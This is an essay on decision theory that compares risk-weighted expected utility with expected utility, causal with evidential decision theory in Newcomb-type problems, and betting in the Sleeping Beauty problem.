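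REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, x₂ the next worst and so on, and p₂ is her credence that she will get x₂ or something better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility, as Richard Pettigrew explains in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014). If r(p) = p², she is cautious, and if r(p) is the square root of p, she seeks risk. According to a review of Buchak's book from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), this holds even if every dollar is worth the same to her.

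Let r(p) = p², and let nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With B, she has a 0.99 chance of at least a million and a 0.10 chance of five million, so B scores 0.9801 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.9901.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 |

She prefers A to B and D to C, which is the common pattern. The same function also accounts for the small bets. Suppose every dollar is worth the same to her. She refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, because it scores −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, but she accepts an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $10,000.

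The risk function r does not simply distort her beliefs, because she still thinks that tickets 2–11 have a 10 per cent chance between them, and squaring never changes which of two events she would rather bet on. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak links each of the three attitudes to a different feature of preference. Credences correspond to which event an agent would rather bet on, utilities to which exchanges of one outcome for another she considers equal in gambles that rank the events in the same order, and the risk function to how much she cares about what happens in the best event, given its probability. If this is right, two people can agree about the chances and about what every prize is worth, and still choose differently.

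### Risk in the outcomes

The alternative is to change what counts as an outcome. Getting nothing from B differs from getting nothing from D, because someone who chose B could have had a million for certain. We can treat "nothing, after passing up a sure million" as a separate outcome with utility x, and leave the other utilities at 0, 1 and 2. The expected utility of B is then 0.01x + 0.89 + 0.20, which is less than 1 if x is below −9. D still beats C by 0.20 to 0.11. So a person who hates that outcome enough maximises expected utility by choosing the sure million over B and D over C.

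A utility below −9 seems extreme, since it puts this outcome more than nine times as far below an ordinary nothing as a million is above it. But the figure depends on the other utilities. If five million were worth only 1.2 to her, any x below −1 would be enough.

Regret could be what makes the outcome so bad, as the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes several other versions of this strategy. The most general is John Broome's, which says that if it is rational to value winning nothing differently in different lotteries, the description of the outcome should include whatever makes the difference. In a 2017 paper, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson let the value of an outcome depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. In 2019 they proposed instead that people care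 about chances themselves. Choosing B over A raises the chance of winning nothing from 0 to 1 per cent, while choosing D over C raises it from 89 to 90 per cent, and someone may mind the first increase more than the second. Her attitude to risk would then be one of her desires, distinct from her desire for money.

We can sometimes test a particular redescription. Suppose we change A so that it has one chance in a thousand of paying nothing. Choosing B no longer means passing up a sure million, so someone who chose A only to avoid that regret should switch to B, which now has an expected utility of 1.09 against 0.999 for A. The woman who squares her probabilities should stay with A, which she values at 0.998 against 0.9901 for B. If the person we are testing stays with A, we could still explain her choice by adding another outcome, "nothing, after passing up a nearly sure million", with a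 utility below −9.1. But if we have to add an outcome for every probability, with utilities that follow a regular pattern, we have more or less written a risk function into the list of outcomes.

Pettigrew builds the attitude to risk into the utilities. He treats each prize together with the act that led to it as a separate outcome. He works out how much the prize contributes to the act's risk-weighted score, then divides by the prize's probability to get a new utility. The probability-weighted average of the new utilities equals the old score, so anyone who follows Buchak's rule also maximises expected utility with the new utilities. Buchak had doubted that such a method could be consistent, because two outcomes of equal utility can be ranked in either order, and their weights depend on the order chosen. Pettigrew avoids the problem by pooling them. As a result, Buchak's theory and expected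 utility theory are each a special case of the other.

Pettigrew also has a reason to keep expected utility. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), he recalls his argument that if an agent violates the theory, her preferences do not match her estimates of what her acts are worth. Buchak illustrates the argument with a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each worth 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Someone who maximises expected utility values each bet at 50, and someone who squares probabilities values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that a score for an act ranks it as a means to the agent's ends and does not estimate how it will turn out. She adds that someone who cares more about the worse outcomes has no reason to count all errors equally.

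Buchak also objects to the new utilities themselves. Pettigrew's recipe gives the outcomes of B utilities of 0 for nothing, 1.09 for a million and 0.2 for five million, so winning five million from B appears to be worse than winning one million from it. Subtracting 2 from each of the original utilities makes no difference to any choice, but the recipe then gives −3.98 for nothing, −1.09 for a million and 0 for five million, which makes five million the best outcome. If there is any fact about which of these prizes the agent would rather win from B, Pettigrew's utilities cannot represent it.

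Pettigrew could answer that the utilities he assigns her only summarise her choices and need not correspond to anything she feels. That would be consistent, but it would weaken the case for calling her attitude to risk a value, because being able to include the attitude in something we call "utility" doesn't show that she wants or dislikes anything.

### Which differences may matter?

If we may divide outcomes however we like, any set of choices maximises expected utility. Take someone who picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. We can treat "an apple when the alternative was a banana" and "an apple when the alternative was a cherry" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other fruit. We then give a utility of 1 to whatever she picked and 0 to whatever she turned down. Her choices then maximise expected utility, although someone with these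 preferences might pay for a series of trades that returns her to the fruit she started with. Buchak adds that with no limits on how we divide outcomes, we could also attribute any credences to her.

Some theorists accept this. They use expected utility to organise a description of people's beliefs and desires, and do not treat it as a standard anyone could fail to meet. But if everyone follows the rule by definition, we learn nothing about how a person decides from the fact that she follows it.

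Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them could give a rational person grounds for preferring one. Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, discusses this principle alongside an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. They tend to have the opposite preference when the experimenters describe the certain option as 400 deaths. If nothing could make it rational to prefer 200 survivors out of 600 to 400 deaths out of 600, these are one outcome, and we can't excuse the change of preference by treating them as two.

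Broome's principle restricts values. Expected utility theory alone requires only coherence, but with the principle added, it also requires people to be indifferent between some things, however they feel about them.

Bermúdez objects that Broome's principle is circular as a guide to criticising people, because we need to know which preferences are rational before we can apply it. In Allais's case, disappointment is fairly easy to accept as a difference between outcomes, since it is unpleasant and people have reason to avoid unpleasant feelings. But suppose the woman who prefers A expects no disappointment, and would make the same choice if she knew she would forget the offer overnight. She thinks that a 10 per cent chance of four million more does not make up for a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. To decide whether Broome's principle lets us distinguish outcomes on this basis, we have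 to decide whether her preference is rational, which is what Buchak and the defenders of expected utility disagree about.

Another suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to choose the description that best balances simplicity and fit with the rest of a person's preferences. This would count against inventing an outcome for each fruit and each alternative. It might also favour a risk function over hundreds of special outcomes if the person is cautious in the same way about money, health and holidays.

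Buchak's theory also has a difficulty with how outcomes are described. Someone who squares probabilities is indifferent between a sure utility of 1 and an even chance of 4 or 0, since 0.5² × 4 = 1.

But if she tosses a coin to choose between them, the combined gamble scores only 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75. The first term, 0.5625, is for her three-in-four chance of getting at least 1, and the second, 0.1875, is for her one-in-four chance of getting 4. So she would pay to avoid tossing a coin between two things she likes equally. In *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson treat this as a serious fault and defend a different rule that avoids it.

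The same feature means that someone who follows Buchak's theory can't safely treat a million as a final outcome if she is uncertain what the money will do for her. Evaluating the prizes first and the lottery afterwards can give her a different answer from evaluating everything at once, whereas someone who maximises expected utility gets the same answer either way. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that this problem makes it hard for Buchak's theory to explain the Allais choices, and Buchak responds to them in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

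### Plans that the agent overturns

Suppose the woman who squares probabilities draws her ticket, and the organiser tells her whether it is one of tickets 12–100. If it is, she gets a million. If it isn't, she chooses between a million and a gamble that pays five million on tickets 2–11 and nothing on ticket 1.

Before the draw, planning to take the million amounts to choosing A, and planning to gamble to choosing B. She prefers the first plan, which scores 1 against 0.9901 for the second. Then she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. Her credence that the gamble will pay is now 10/11, which r converts to about 0.83, so the gamble scores about 1.65 and the million still scores 1. She gambles, although her tastes haven't changed and she has updated her credences correctly.

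She changes her mind because the weight of an outcome depends on the whole gamble it belongs to. Before the draw, the chance of five million has a weight of 0.01, a tenth of its probability. After the news, its weight is about nine tenths of its probability.

Other rules that fit the Allais choices have the same problem. Suppose tickets 12–100 pay nothing, so her two plans amount to C and D. If she learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, she faces the same choice as before, between a million and the gamble. An agent who decides afresh, looking only at what can still happen, must choose the same way in both cases. So anyone who prefers A to B and D to C, and decides afresh, will abandon her plan in one of them. Her preferences violate the independence axiom, which says roughly that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each with the same chance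 of some third prize.

Rachael Briggs argues that a sophisticated chooser, who plans around her expected change of mind, can miss out on a free gain. Suppose the woman can either choose between A and B now, or accept a bonus worth 0.005 for hearing about her ticket first. She knows that if she accepts, she will then choose B, which scores 0.9951 with the bonus. So she refuses and chooses A, which scores 1. But if she had accepted the bonus and then chosen A, she would have had 1.005 whichever ticket she drew.

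Briggs says that this better course was available because the woman could have taken each of its steps. Buchak replies that she could not have chosen the whole course at any one time. A sophisticated chooser treats her later self much like another person, and two people can each make the best choice given what the other does, yet end up with a result that both like less than another. Buchak argues that if we don't call either of those people irrational, we shouldn't call either stage of the woman's life irrational.

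A resolute chooser accepts the bonus, keeps to her plan and takes the million. But by then she prefers to gamble, and it is unclear what it means to choose against everything she prefers at the time. If she takes the million because she cares about keeping to plans, her resoluteness is another value, and we should include it when we describe the outcomes. If she doesn't care about that, it is hard to see what would motivate her to take it.

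Peter Hammond turned such cases into a general argument for expected utility. He requires an agent to treat the same remaining problem the same way, whether it stands alone or forms part of a larger decision tree. He shows that only someone who maximises expected utility and conditionalises can always carry out the plan that seemed best at the start. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen reject the requirement. Machina holds that the risks a person has already run can affect how she should value what is left, so someone who has just missed an 89 per cent chance of a million may choose differently from someone who has just escaped an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Hammond's argument therefore restricts which scoring rules we can combine with deciding afresh, but someone can keep risk weighting by giving up deciding afresh.

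Brian Weatherson has recently argued against risk weighting from a principle that covers only problems in which the agent makes a single choice. His principle is that if it is rational to decide in advance to do something on reaching a certain point, it is rational to do it on getting there. The woman makes only one choice in the version without the bonus. Her rule makes it rational to plan on taking the million, but rational to gamble when the time comes. Sophisticated planning cannot help her, because she has no earlier choice to adjust. Weatherson concludes that r(p) must equal p, which leaves ordinary expected utility.

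The principle is attractive because "What should I do if my ticket is one of the first eleven?" and "My ticket is one of the first eleven, so what should I do?" sound like the same question. Defenders of risk weighting can reply that the first question is about a whole plan, which gets part of its value from tickets 12–100, while the second is only about what remains once those tickets are ruled out. Weatherson accepts that violating his principle does not expose anyone to a sure loss, so he objects only that the two answers are inconsistent.

 

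The reply is coherent, but it means that the woman will give different answers if a friend asks her before the draw what she should do with a low ticket, and asks again after she has drawn one. She learned nothing from the draw beyond what the friend had already asked her to suppose. She can accept the change, or she can stick to her first answer by adding to her scoring rule a commitment to earlier plans, which someone who maximises expected utility doesn't need.

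## Do causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about the rule or about what to believe?

Before an agent can apply any scoring rule, she has to work out which gamble each of her acts amounts to. A follower of CDT and a follower of EDT can score gambles in the same way and still choose differently, because they suppose different things when they consider an act. So they seem to disagree about the decision rule. But several philosophers have argued that the two would agree if they had the right beliefs, and one might also think that a follower of CDT just cares about different things.

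### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the best-known case of disagreement in 1969. A woman on a game show sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She is 99 per cent confident that he predicted correctly, whichever choice she makes, and every dollar is worth the same to her.

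| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For a follower of EDT, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes one. A follower of FDT also takes one, because she supposes that the predictor's forecast varies with the output of her decision procedure.

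A follower of CDT reasons that the million is either in the box or not, and that nothing she does now can change which. If p is her credence that the box is full, one box is worth 1,000,000p to her and both boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she takes both whatever p is. Decision theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one, because it is better in every state and her choice does not affect the state. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a related argument that goes back to Nozick. If she could look inside the opaque box, she would want both boxes whatever she saw. She already knows what she would choose if she were better informed, so it seems she should choose it now.

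People who take one box reply that they nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. People who take both answer that they could never have won the million, because the predictor had left their box empty, and that they took all the money available. Neither side disputes what the other says about the boxes, the predictor or the usual results.

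### One formula, two kinds of supposition

Both calculations fit the formula from the umbrella example, EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o), and Kment credits the general idea to Joyce. The theories differ only over how to read the "if". In EDT, the agent uses her credence in the outcome given the act. In the simplest version of CDT, she uses her credence that the outcome *would* result if she did the act. In David Lewis's version, she lists the ways outcomes might depend on her acts, then weights each by her credence in it, without conditioning on what she does.

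English marks the difference by the mood of the verb. The essay *Causal decision theories* contrasts "If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot John F. Kennedy, somebody else did" with "If Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot John F. Kennedy, somebody else would have". Most people accept the first sentence, since somebody certainly shot Kennedy, and many of them reject the second. Their beliefs about the shooting are the same in both cases, but they make a different kind of supposition in each.

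The same goes for the woman with the boxes. Whichever theory she follows, she can suppose in either way that she takes one box. The probability that the box is full is 0.99 in the first way and p in the second. Which theory she follows depends on which figure she uses when she chooses. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, likewise holds that the two theories have the same epistemic set-up. A follower of CDT accepts that taking one box is evidence of the million, but doesn't think that this is a reason to take one box.

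That is a good argument that the dispute is about the rule, specifically the supposition rule. Someone who thinks the dispute is about belief would have to show that the two suppositions give the same figures for anyone who has thought hard enough about her situation.

### The smoking lesion

In the early 1980s Ellery Eells tried to show this for a case that had seemed to count against EDT. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so a follower of EDT who enjoys smoking apparently has to give it up, even though it is harmless, just to avoid evidence that they have the lesion.

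Suppose half the population has the lesion. Cigarette cravings affect 80 per cent of people with the lesion and 20 per cent of people without it. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90 per cent of people with the craving smoke, and 10 per cent of people without the craving do. Half of those with the lesion get cancer and nobody else does. Smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100. Somebody who knows only these figures should have a credence of 0.74 in the lesion given that she smokes and 0.26 given that she abstains. Smoking then has an evidential value of −27 and abstaining of −13, so a follower of EDT abstains.

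Eells replied that a rational person deciding whether to smoke knows more than this. His argument, called the tickle defence, assumes that the lesion can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best. She believes this about herself, and by the time she chooses, she also knows what she believes and wants, and how strongly. She therefore learns nothing new about the lesion from lighting a cigarette.

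In the example, when she notices the craving, her credence in the lesion rises to 0.8. It is the same given that she smokes or given that she abstains, so abstaining would not be evidence that she lacks the lesion.

| What she knows about herself | Credence in the lesion if she smokes | If she abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.26 | −27 | −13 |
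| She has the craving | 0.8 | 0.8 | −30 | −40 |
| She has the craving, but the lesion also weakens the will | 0.86 | 0.33 | −33 | −17 |

The last row shows where the defence fails. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's resolve, so that 95 per cent of those with both the craving and the lesion smoke, compared with 60 per cent of those with only the craving. The woman's choice now gives her evidence about the lesion that her craving didn't. A follower of EDT abstains again, while a follower of CDT still smokes.

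Lewis granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. But he pointed out that we can still ask what an only partly rational agent ought to do. Something other than her beliefs and desires may influence her choices, or she may not be able to tell quite how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger answers that to compare two theories as guides, we should look at their best versions, used by agents who can supply the inputs. That seems a fair way to judge the theories, but it doesn't help us tell whether two actual agents follow different rules. People often misjudge their own motives, and when they do, the rules can favour different choices.

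### Thinking about the boxes for longer

If the tickle defence worked everywhere, a woman who follows EDT would also take both of Newcomb's boxes. The predictor presumably relied on something about how she thinks. Once she knew what he had relied on, her choice would give her no further evidence about his prediction.

Brian Skyrms examined whether she could get to that point by deliberating. She compares her credence in the million given that she takes one box with her credence in it given that she takes both. On the payoffs above, one box looks better only while the first exceeds the second by more than 0.001, because a thousand dollars is a thousandth of a million. At first this gap is large, so she leans towards one box. Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to nothing as she becomes certain of either act. So when she is nearly certain of taking one box, the gap falls below 0.001, both boxes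 start to look better, and she becomes less certain of taking one. She settles where the gap is exactly 0.001, almost sure to take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". If she had started out almost certain of taking both, she would have ended up taking both.

Eells responded by giving the agent a desire to decide quickly, which pushes her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that evidential decision theory's account of her preferences doesn't include how fast she likes to decide, and that Eells had therefore proposed a new decision theory.

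Huttegger changes a different assumption. He sees no reason for the woman to stop thinking just because the two acts look equally good. As long as her choice is evidence about the box, she may have more to learn about herself. If she keeps learning, the gap keeps closing until it drops below 0.001, and it stays there. In his model, she ends up taking both boxes wherever she started.

This works only if the agent can discover by reflection everything the predictor used, and Huttegger accepts that the predictor may know more about how she decides than she can discover this way. He says that an agent acts with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she considers correct. On his view, CDT and EDT lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem only for an agent who doubts that she acts with integrity.

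That position is uncomfortable, but the discomfort doesn't mean she has made a mistake. In the original problem, she is 99 per cent confident in the prediction whichever option she takes. If she is still that confident when she has finished deliberating, and has good grounds for it, none of her beliefs needs correcting, and she still has to decide whether to leave the thousand dollars. A similar point applies to the psychological twins. Richard Jeffrey thought that by the time a prisoner has reached a decision, he knows almost as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting. If Jeffrey was right, a follower of EDT could lose her reason to cooperate with her twin just by learning what she has decided.

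### Is a decision an intervention?

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, propose that the two sides have different beliefs about what happens when somebody decides. An intervention, in their sense, produces an event from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If experimenters tossed a coin to settle who would smoke, smokers would be no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion. If everybody uses EDT's formula in Newcomb's problem, a woman who regards her decision as an intervention will think it is no evidence about yesterday's prediction and take both boxes, while a woman who doesn't will take one. In a passage that Stern (2019) quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek write that the dispute does not depend on "any difference in normative principles". Stern notes that they take no position on whether an agent ought to regard her decision as an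 intervention.

Some people who take both boxes may well think like this, suspecting that the predictor's record wouldn't extend to them because they are free to surprise him. But Lewis and many others accept that the record does extend to them and take both boxes anyway. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the predictor has foreseen her choice, whichever it is, can't also regard that choice as independent of whatever he based his prediction on. So Glymour and Meek's proposal attributes to Lewis and the others a belief that the problem rules out.

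Kment also makes the verdict depend on a belief, but he does so with a new rule. He starts from a case of Arif Ahmed's, in which a woman is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on whether the past and the laws rule out her raising it. If they do, she wins $10 by raising it and $1 by keeping it down. If they don't, she loses $1 by raising it and $10 by keeping it down. If she follows CDT, she raises her arm, because she can't affect the past or the laws and raising it is $9 better in either case. But if she raises it, then the past and the laws didn't rule that out, so she is certain to lose $1, whereas she is certain to win $1 by keeping it down.

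Kment thinks she should keep her arm down. He proposes that an agent evaluate her options in two ways: as EDT requires, assuming that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, and as CDT requires, assuming that they don't. She then averages the two results, weighted by her credence in each assumption. This credence is about the world, not about which decision theory is correct. Two people who followed Kment's rule could make different choices in some versions of Newcomb's problem purely because they disagreed about determinism. But an orthodox follower of CDT can be certain of determinism and still raise her arm. Kment's proposal therefore shows how people who share a rule can choose differently because of their beliefs, but the people who have been arguing about Newcomb's problem don't share his rule.

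### Causes from the agent's point of view

Frank Ramsey thought that an agent's choice can't be evidence about the past for her while she is making it, although it can be for other people or for her later. If he was right, a follower of EDT takes both boxes. Huttegger mentions a related debate about whether an agent can assign probabilities to acts she is still deliberating about. Wolfgang Spohn held in 1977 that she can't. In that case she has no ordinary conditional credences given those acts either, because her credence in rain given that she takes an umbrella is her credence in both divided by her credence in taking it. EDT in its usual form needs those conditional credences, so it couldn't evaluate her options.

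In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (2018), Huw Price and Yang Liu try to reconcile the theories from the other direction, by keeping the evidence and questioning the causal beliefs. Normally, A causes B exactly when it would make sense for somebody who wanted B to do A in order to get it. Most causal theorists would say that doing A makes sense because A causes B. Price and Liu suggest that we may instead call A a cause of B because doing A is a sensible way to get B.

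Price and Liu take their main example from Michael Dummett. A man notices that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. This goes on for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", even though somebody must have sealed the envelope the day before. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem because, whatever the envelope contains, he would save tuppence by keeping quiet.

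A follower of CDT will object that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the absence of a bill. Price and Liu ask how she knows. If she relies on some independent test, such as that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why a rational person should care about causes in that sense when the man who ignores them keeps avoiding bills. If she instead tests for causes by asking what it would be rational to do, she can't appeal to causes to show that saying "Click!" is irrational, because that is what's in dispute. Price and Liu think it doesn't help her to say that the envelope would have contained no bills even if he had kept quiet, because someone who thinks "Click!" works will deny that too.

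They don't conclude that every correlation is worth acting on. People who give up smoking to lower their probability of cancer have the lesion as often as comparable smokers, so they get cancer just as often and have less pleasure. A follower of CDT can point this out without relying on any contested claim about causes, but she can't make the same argument about Newcomb's problem, where both sides agree that people who take one box end up richer.

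If Price and Liu are right, the woman who takes one box can say that her choice brings it about that the box is full, and CDT and EDT then recommend the same choice. They compare their view with Lewis's view that nothing should be called "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain a rational person's credences. Price and Liu think that, likewise, nothing should be called a "cause" unless it can be shown to be connected with rational action.

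One objection to this is that we use causes for more than choosing. A bystander who will never face the boxes can ask why the million is there, and the natural answer is that the predictor studied the woman and formed an expectation. Her choice today is not part of that answer. If that is what we mean by a cause, a follower of CDT can say that rational action tracks causes and that she has no deeper explanation of why it should. Price and Liu would call that mysterious. But a follower of EDT also has to stop explaining somewhere, and at that point she mostly replies that her side gets rich, which followers of CDT have always admitted.

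Their view also creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep beliefs and decision rules separate. In the disputed cases, the woman has to know what it is rational to do before she can say what causes what. Her causal beliefs therefore come partly from her decision rule, so she can't settle them first and then apply the rule.

### Learning what to expect from one's acts

Abram Demski has suggested that experience would make the two kinds of supposition agree. Suppose the woman plays Newcomb's game every week and has a credence of 1/2 that the box is full. As a follower of CDT, she calculates 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. But if she sometimes takes one box as an experiment, and the predictor foresees her experiments as well as her other choices, she will find that taking one box yields about 990,000 on average and taking both yields about 11,000. Demski, in *CDT=EDT=UDT*,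 grants that an agent may not know how to reason about a single unfamiliar problem. But if the results of her acts keep differing predictably from her expectations, she ought eventually to correct those expectations. Her expectation for each act will then match the average result when she does it, which is the figure that a follower of EDT uses.

A follower of CDT can answer that she has nothing to correct. She never predicted that she would leave with $501,000. If someone had asked her for a forecast after she took both boxes, she would have said about $11,000, like everybody else. The 501,000 is a number for comparing acts, like Buchak's risk-weighted scores, so experience doesn't refute it.

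Still, acting on such figures can lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at a dollar each, of which a customer may buy at most one. He has put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and his predictions are right three times out of four. Since he predicts at most one purchase, she must give at least one box an even chance or better of containing $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to her. Following CDT, she buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. Because she could have predicted the loss, it counts against her rule, but it doesn't show that she believed anything false.

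What she learns also depends on how she experiments. If she let a coin decide, and the predictor couldn't foresee the coin, her choices would have no connection with what was in the opaque box. She would then find that taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more, as a follower of CDT would say. She would have two sets of results, one for choices the predictor could foresee and one for choices he couldn't, and would still have to decide which to apply to her present choice. The first set seems more relevant to a choice she makes by deliberating, but a follower of CDT would say that the second set shows the effects of her acts.

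An agent also can't learn from an act she never performs. Demski describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor fills the larger one only if a simulation of the agent, on seeing it full, leaves the smaller box. So no real agent ever sees a full box and takes both. An agent who starts out believing that taking both would be a catastrophe will leave the smaller box every time and never find out whether she was right. The same essay proposes that an agent who sees the full box should allow for the possibility that she is the simulation, which is a question about who she is. Demski later added a note that he no longer endorses the direction the essay advocates, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

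### Does a follower of CDT care only about her own effects?

According to Kment, causal theorists often summarise their view as the advice to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. This suggests that we could also describe the woman who takes both boxes as following EDT but valuing only what she herself brings about. Neither choice brings about the million, but taking both boxes brings about a gain of $1,000. So we can give taking both a utility of 1,000 and taking one a utility of 0, whatever the opaque box contains. A follower of EDT with these utilities takes both boxes however good the predictor is.

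This description explains why she doesn't care whether her act is a good sign. Some people do have such values. For example, a donor might want to make a difference to somebody's life, and take no satisfaction in her gift being evidence that other people are generous.

But the woman on the game show wants the million, so she hopes the box is full. In Jeffrey's theory, the standard form of EDT, she ranks propositions she can't make true as well as her own acts. If she valued only the effects of her acts, she would be indifferent between "the box is full" and "the box is empty", and she isn't. Kment thinks the talk of effects is wrong even as a summary of the rule. In his view, an agent should judge an act by how likely a good outcome is, given that everything her decision doesn't affect is as it actually is. An agent who reasons this way can value the whole outcome, including the million,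 and use her causal beliefs only to decide what to hold fixed.

The description can also lead to a wrong prediction about what an agent will choose. Suppose she can pay $500 to open a box, which contains $1,500 if a 99 per cent accurate predictor expected her to open it and nothing otherwise. She can gain or lose money only by her own act, so it makes no difference whether she values only her own effects. She thinks she probably won't open the box, and her credence that it is full is 0.2. If she follows CDT, she values opening it at 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 500 = −200 and leaves it shut. A follower of EDT with the same values would open it, because she values opening it at 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 500 = 985.

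We can force a match with a different recipe. For each act and each state of the world, we take the original utility, multiply it by her credence in the state, and divide by her credence in the state given the act. The conditional credences then cancel out, and EDT's formula gives exactly the figures that CDT gave before. If the woman in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 1/2 that the box is full, her new utilities are:

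| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | about 505,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 50,050,000 | about 505 |

Weighted by 0.99 and 0.01, these utilities come to 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, as CDT requires. But they make $1,001,000 worth about a hundred times as much to her as $1,000,000. If the predictor were right only 90 per cent of the time, the utility of $1,001,000 would drop from 50 million to about 5 million, although she would feel the same about money. Her utilities would therefore depend on her credences about the predictor, which Savage's conditions for separating values from beliefs rule out.

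## Can beliefs about who and when one is be settled without a decision rule?

An agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem could know everything about the boxes, the predictor and the simulation, and still wonder whether she is the real player or the simulated one. Philosophers call a belief about who, where or when one is a self-locating belief. Evidence can settle a belief about the weather before an agent chooses anything, but philosophers disagree about what the evidence supports in the best-known example of a self-locating belief. Many have tried to find out by asking how an agent with each belief would bet.

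In this example, which Adam Elga discussed in 2000, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that she woke, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. What should her credence in heads be at that point?

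Halfers say that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. It was 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders say it should be 1/3, because it could be Monday after heads, Monday after tails or Tuesday after tails, and she has no reason to favour any of these. If the experimenters did this a thousand times, about 500 of her roughly 1,500 awakenings would follow heads.

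Both answers are awkward. A thirder's credence in heads drops overnight, although nothing unexpected has happened. A halfer who divides her credence in tails equally between the two days assigns 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. If she then learns that it is Monday, conditionalisation raises her credence in heads to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3, even though the experimenters could have waited until Monday night to toss the coin. David Lewis accepted this result. "Double halfers" say that her credence should stay at 1/2, which means giving up ordinary conditionalisation for beliefs about who and when one is.

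### The price of a ticket

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, somebody offers to sell her, for £x, a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She wants to make as much money as she can over the whole experiment, and every pound is worth the same to her.

If she follows CDT, she considers only the ticket in front of her, because her choice now can't affect what she does on the other day. With a credence of 1/3 in heads, she values buying at 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x, so she pays up to 2/3. With a credence of 1/2, she values it at 1/2 − x, so she pays up to 1/2.

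If she follows EDT, she assumes she would make the same choice at any other awakening, since she would be in exactly the same position. So if she buys and the coin landed tails, she buys two tickets. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, buying has an expected value of 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she pays up to 2/3. With a credence of 1/3, the expected value is 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − 5x/3, so she pays up to 4/5.

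She could also have chosen a policy on Sunday. She would then have had a credence of 1/2 in heads, where she buys one ticket, and 1/2 in tails, where she buys two, so her expected gain would again be 1 − 3x/2. The best policy is therefore to pay up to 2/3 per ticket.

| Decision rule | Credence in heads on waking | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 1/3 | 4/5 |
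| CDT | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best policy chosen on Sunday | – | 2/3 |

A thirder who follows EDT buys the bet at 75p, although on Sunday she would have expected to lose 12.5p by doing so. A halfer who follows CDT refuses the bet at 60p and gives up an expected gain of 10p.

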